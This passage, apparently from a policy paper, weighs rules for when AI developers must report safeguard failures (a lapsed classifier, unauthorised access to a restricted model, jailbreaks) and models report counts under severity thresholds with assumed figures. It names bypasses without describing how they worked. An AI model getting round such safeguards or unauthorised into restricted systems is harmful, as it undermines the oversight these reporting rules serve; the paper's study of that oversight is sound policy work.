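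Ortega's definition is easier to apply to this case. If Anthropic had claimed in a national security case that classifiers checked this traffic, the claim was false for eleven months, and that would lead to a report without anyone having to settle how much danger it created. A presumption of misuse whenever a required classifier is not running would also lead to a report. Either would be a sensible addition to the exploitation rule. An eleven-month gap in a safeguard that was supposed to run all the time is much closer to the Connecticut plant than an ordinary jailbreak is.

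The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview is most clearly reportable under the exploitation rule, because people without permission used a restricted model for about two weeks, and the developer does not have to know why. It would probably also be reportable under the evidence rule, but only after an argument about whether a group of curious people had increased the risk of a severe cyberattack. It would probably not be reportable under the deadline rule if Anthropic closed the access within 30 days of learning about it, which is a good reason not to rely on that rule alone.

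The exploitation and deadline rules therefore work better together than separately. Developers would report exploited flaws immediately, and severe unexploited flaws only if they missed the deadline to fix them. All other flaws, including the Fable 5 bypass and the bounty finding, would go in the register. A developer that found forty flaws and fixed them would file forty short register entries and no incident reports, which removes most of the penalty for looking for flaws.

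A register entry could turn into a report after 30 days, but the developer's delay would trigger the report, even if the developer had never made the entry. The Frontier Model Forum might object that sharing information would still lead to a legal duty. That objection would be correct if officials could fine a company simply for making an entry.

If the authority published a total of reported failures for each company, newspapers would rank the developers by it, and the company that tested most would probably come last. The authority could instead publish totals for the whole industry, along with the number of hours spent testing. Gomez and colleagues, writing about a different kind of AI harm, suggest that the useful signal is an abnormal change in a rate. A sudden rise in biology jailbreaks per thousand hours of testing would deserve attention, while a rise in the raw total might only mean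 that someone had started offering a bounty for jailbreaks.

### How a severity threshold changes the yearly count

An example makes the objection about numbers easier to judge. The example's figures are all assumptions, because nobody has published the real ones. Suppose all frontier developers together confirm 400 distinct weaknesses in a year, counting jailbreaks with the same cause as one. Suppose also that a scale like Anthropic's exists for every kind of harm, and that graders place 200 of the weaknesses at level 0, 120 at level 1, 56 at level 2, 20 at level 3 and 4 at level 4.

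If each level is five times as serious as the one below, which fits Anthropic's draft, a weakness counts as 0 at level 0, 1 at level 1, 5 at level 2, 25 at level 3 and 125 at level 4. The 400 weaknesses then total 1,400. The last column assumes that an official needs five working days to check a report and works 220 days a year.

| Developers report | Reports a year | Share of total severity covered | Officials needed |
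|---|---|---|---|
| Every weakness | 400 | 100% | 9.1 |
| Level 1 and above | 200 | 100% | 4.5 |
| Level 2 and above | 80 | 91% | 1.8 |
| Level 3 and above | 24 | 71% | 0.5 |
| Level 4 only | 4 | 36% | 0.1 |

A threshold at level 3 would remove 94% of the reports and keep 71% of the severity. Raising it to level 4 would remove only 20 more reports a year but halve the severity covered. If these numbers were roughly right, limiting reports to "critical" jailbreaks would save half an official's time, but the legislature would lose most of the information it wanted. Even if every weakness had to be reported, the authority would need only about nine people to handle the reports, so whether there are "too many" depends partly on what the government is willing to spend.

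The shares depend heavily on how much more serious each level is assumed to be than the one below. If each level were only twice as serious, a threshold at level 3 would cover about a third of the total, and level 2 would be the better choice. The number of reports also depends on how failures are grouped. If each weakness allowed ten working jailbreaks and the law counted each jailbreak separately, the 24 reports at level 3 and above would become 240.

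The deadline rule would reduce the number of reports further. If developers fixed three-quarters of the 24 severe weaknesses within 30 days, the authority would receive six reports a year and could examine each one properly. The other 18 would appear only in the register.

The way graders treat secrecy could change the count as much as the threshold does. Suppose half of the 56 weaknesses at level 2 are there only because the finder is keeping them confidential. If graders treated those 28 as public, they would rise to level 3, and the number of reports at level 3 and above would go from 24 to 52, although no model had become less safe.

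Developers could also lower the count. If they graded a quarter of the level 3 weaknesses one level too low, the number of reports would fall from 24 to 19. Officials who saw only the reports could not tell that five were missing. With a register, they could have outside specialists regrade a random sample of the level 2 entries each year.
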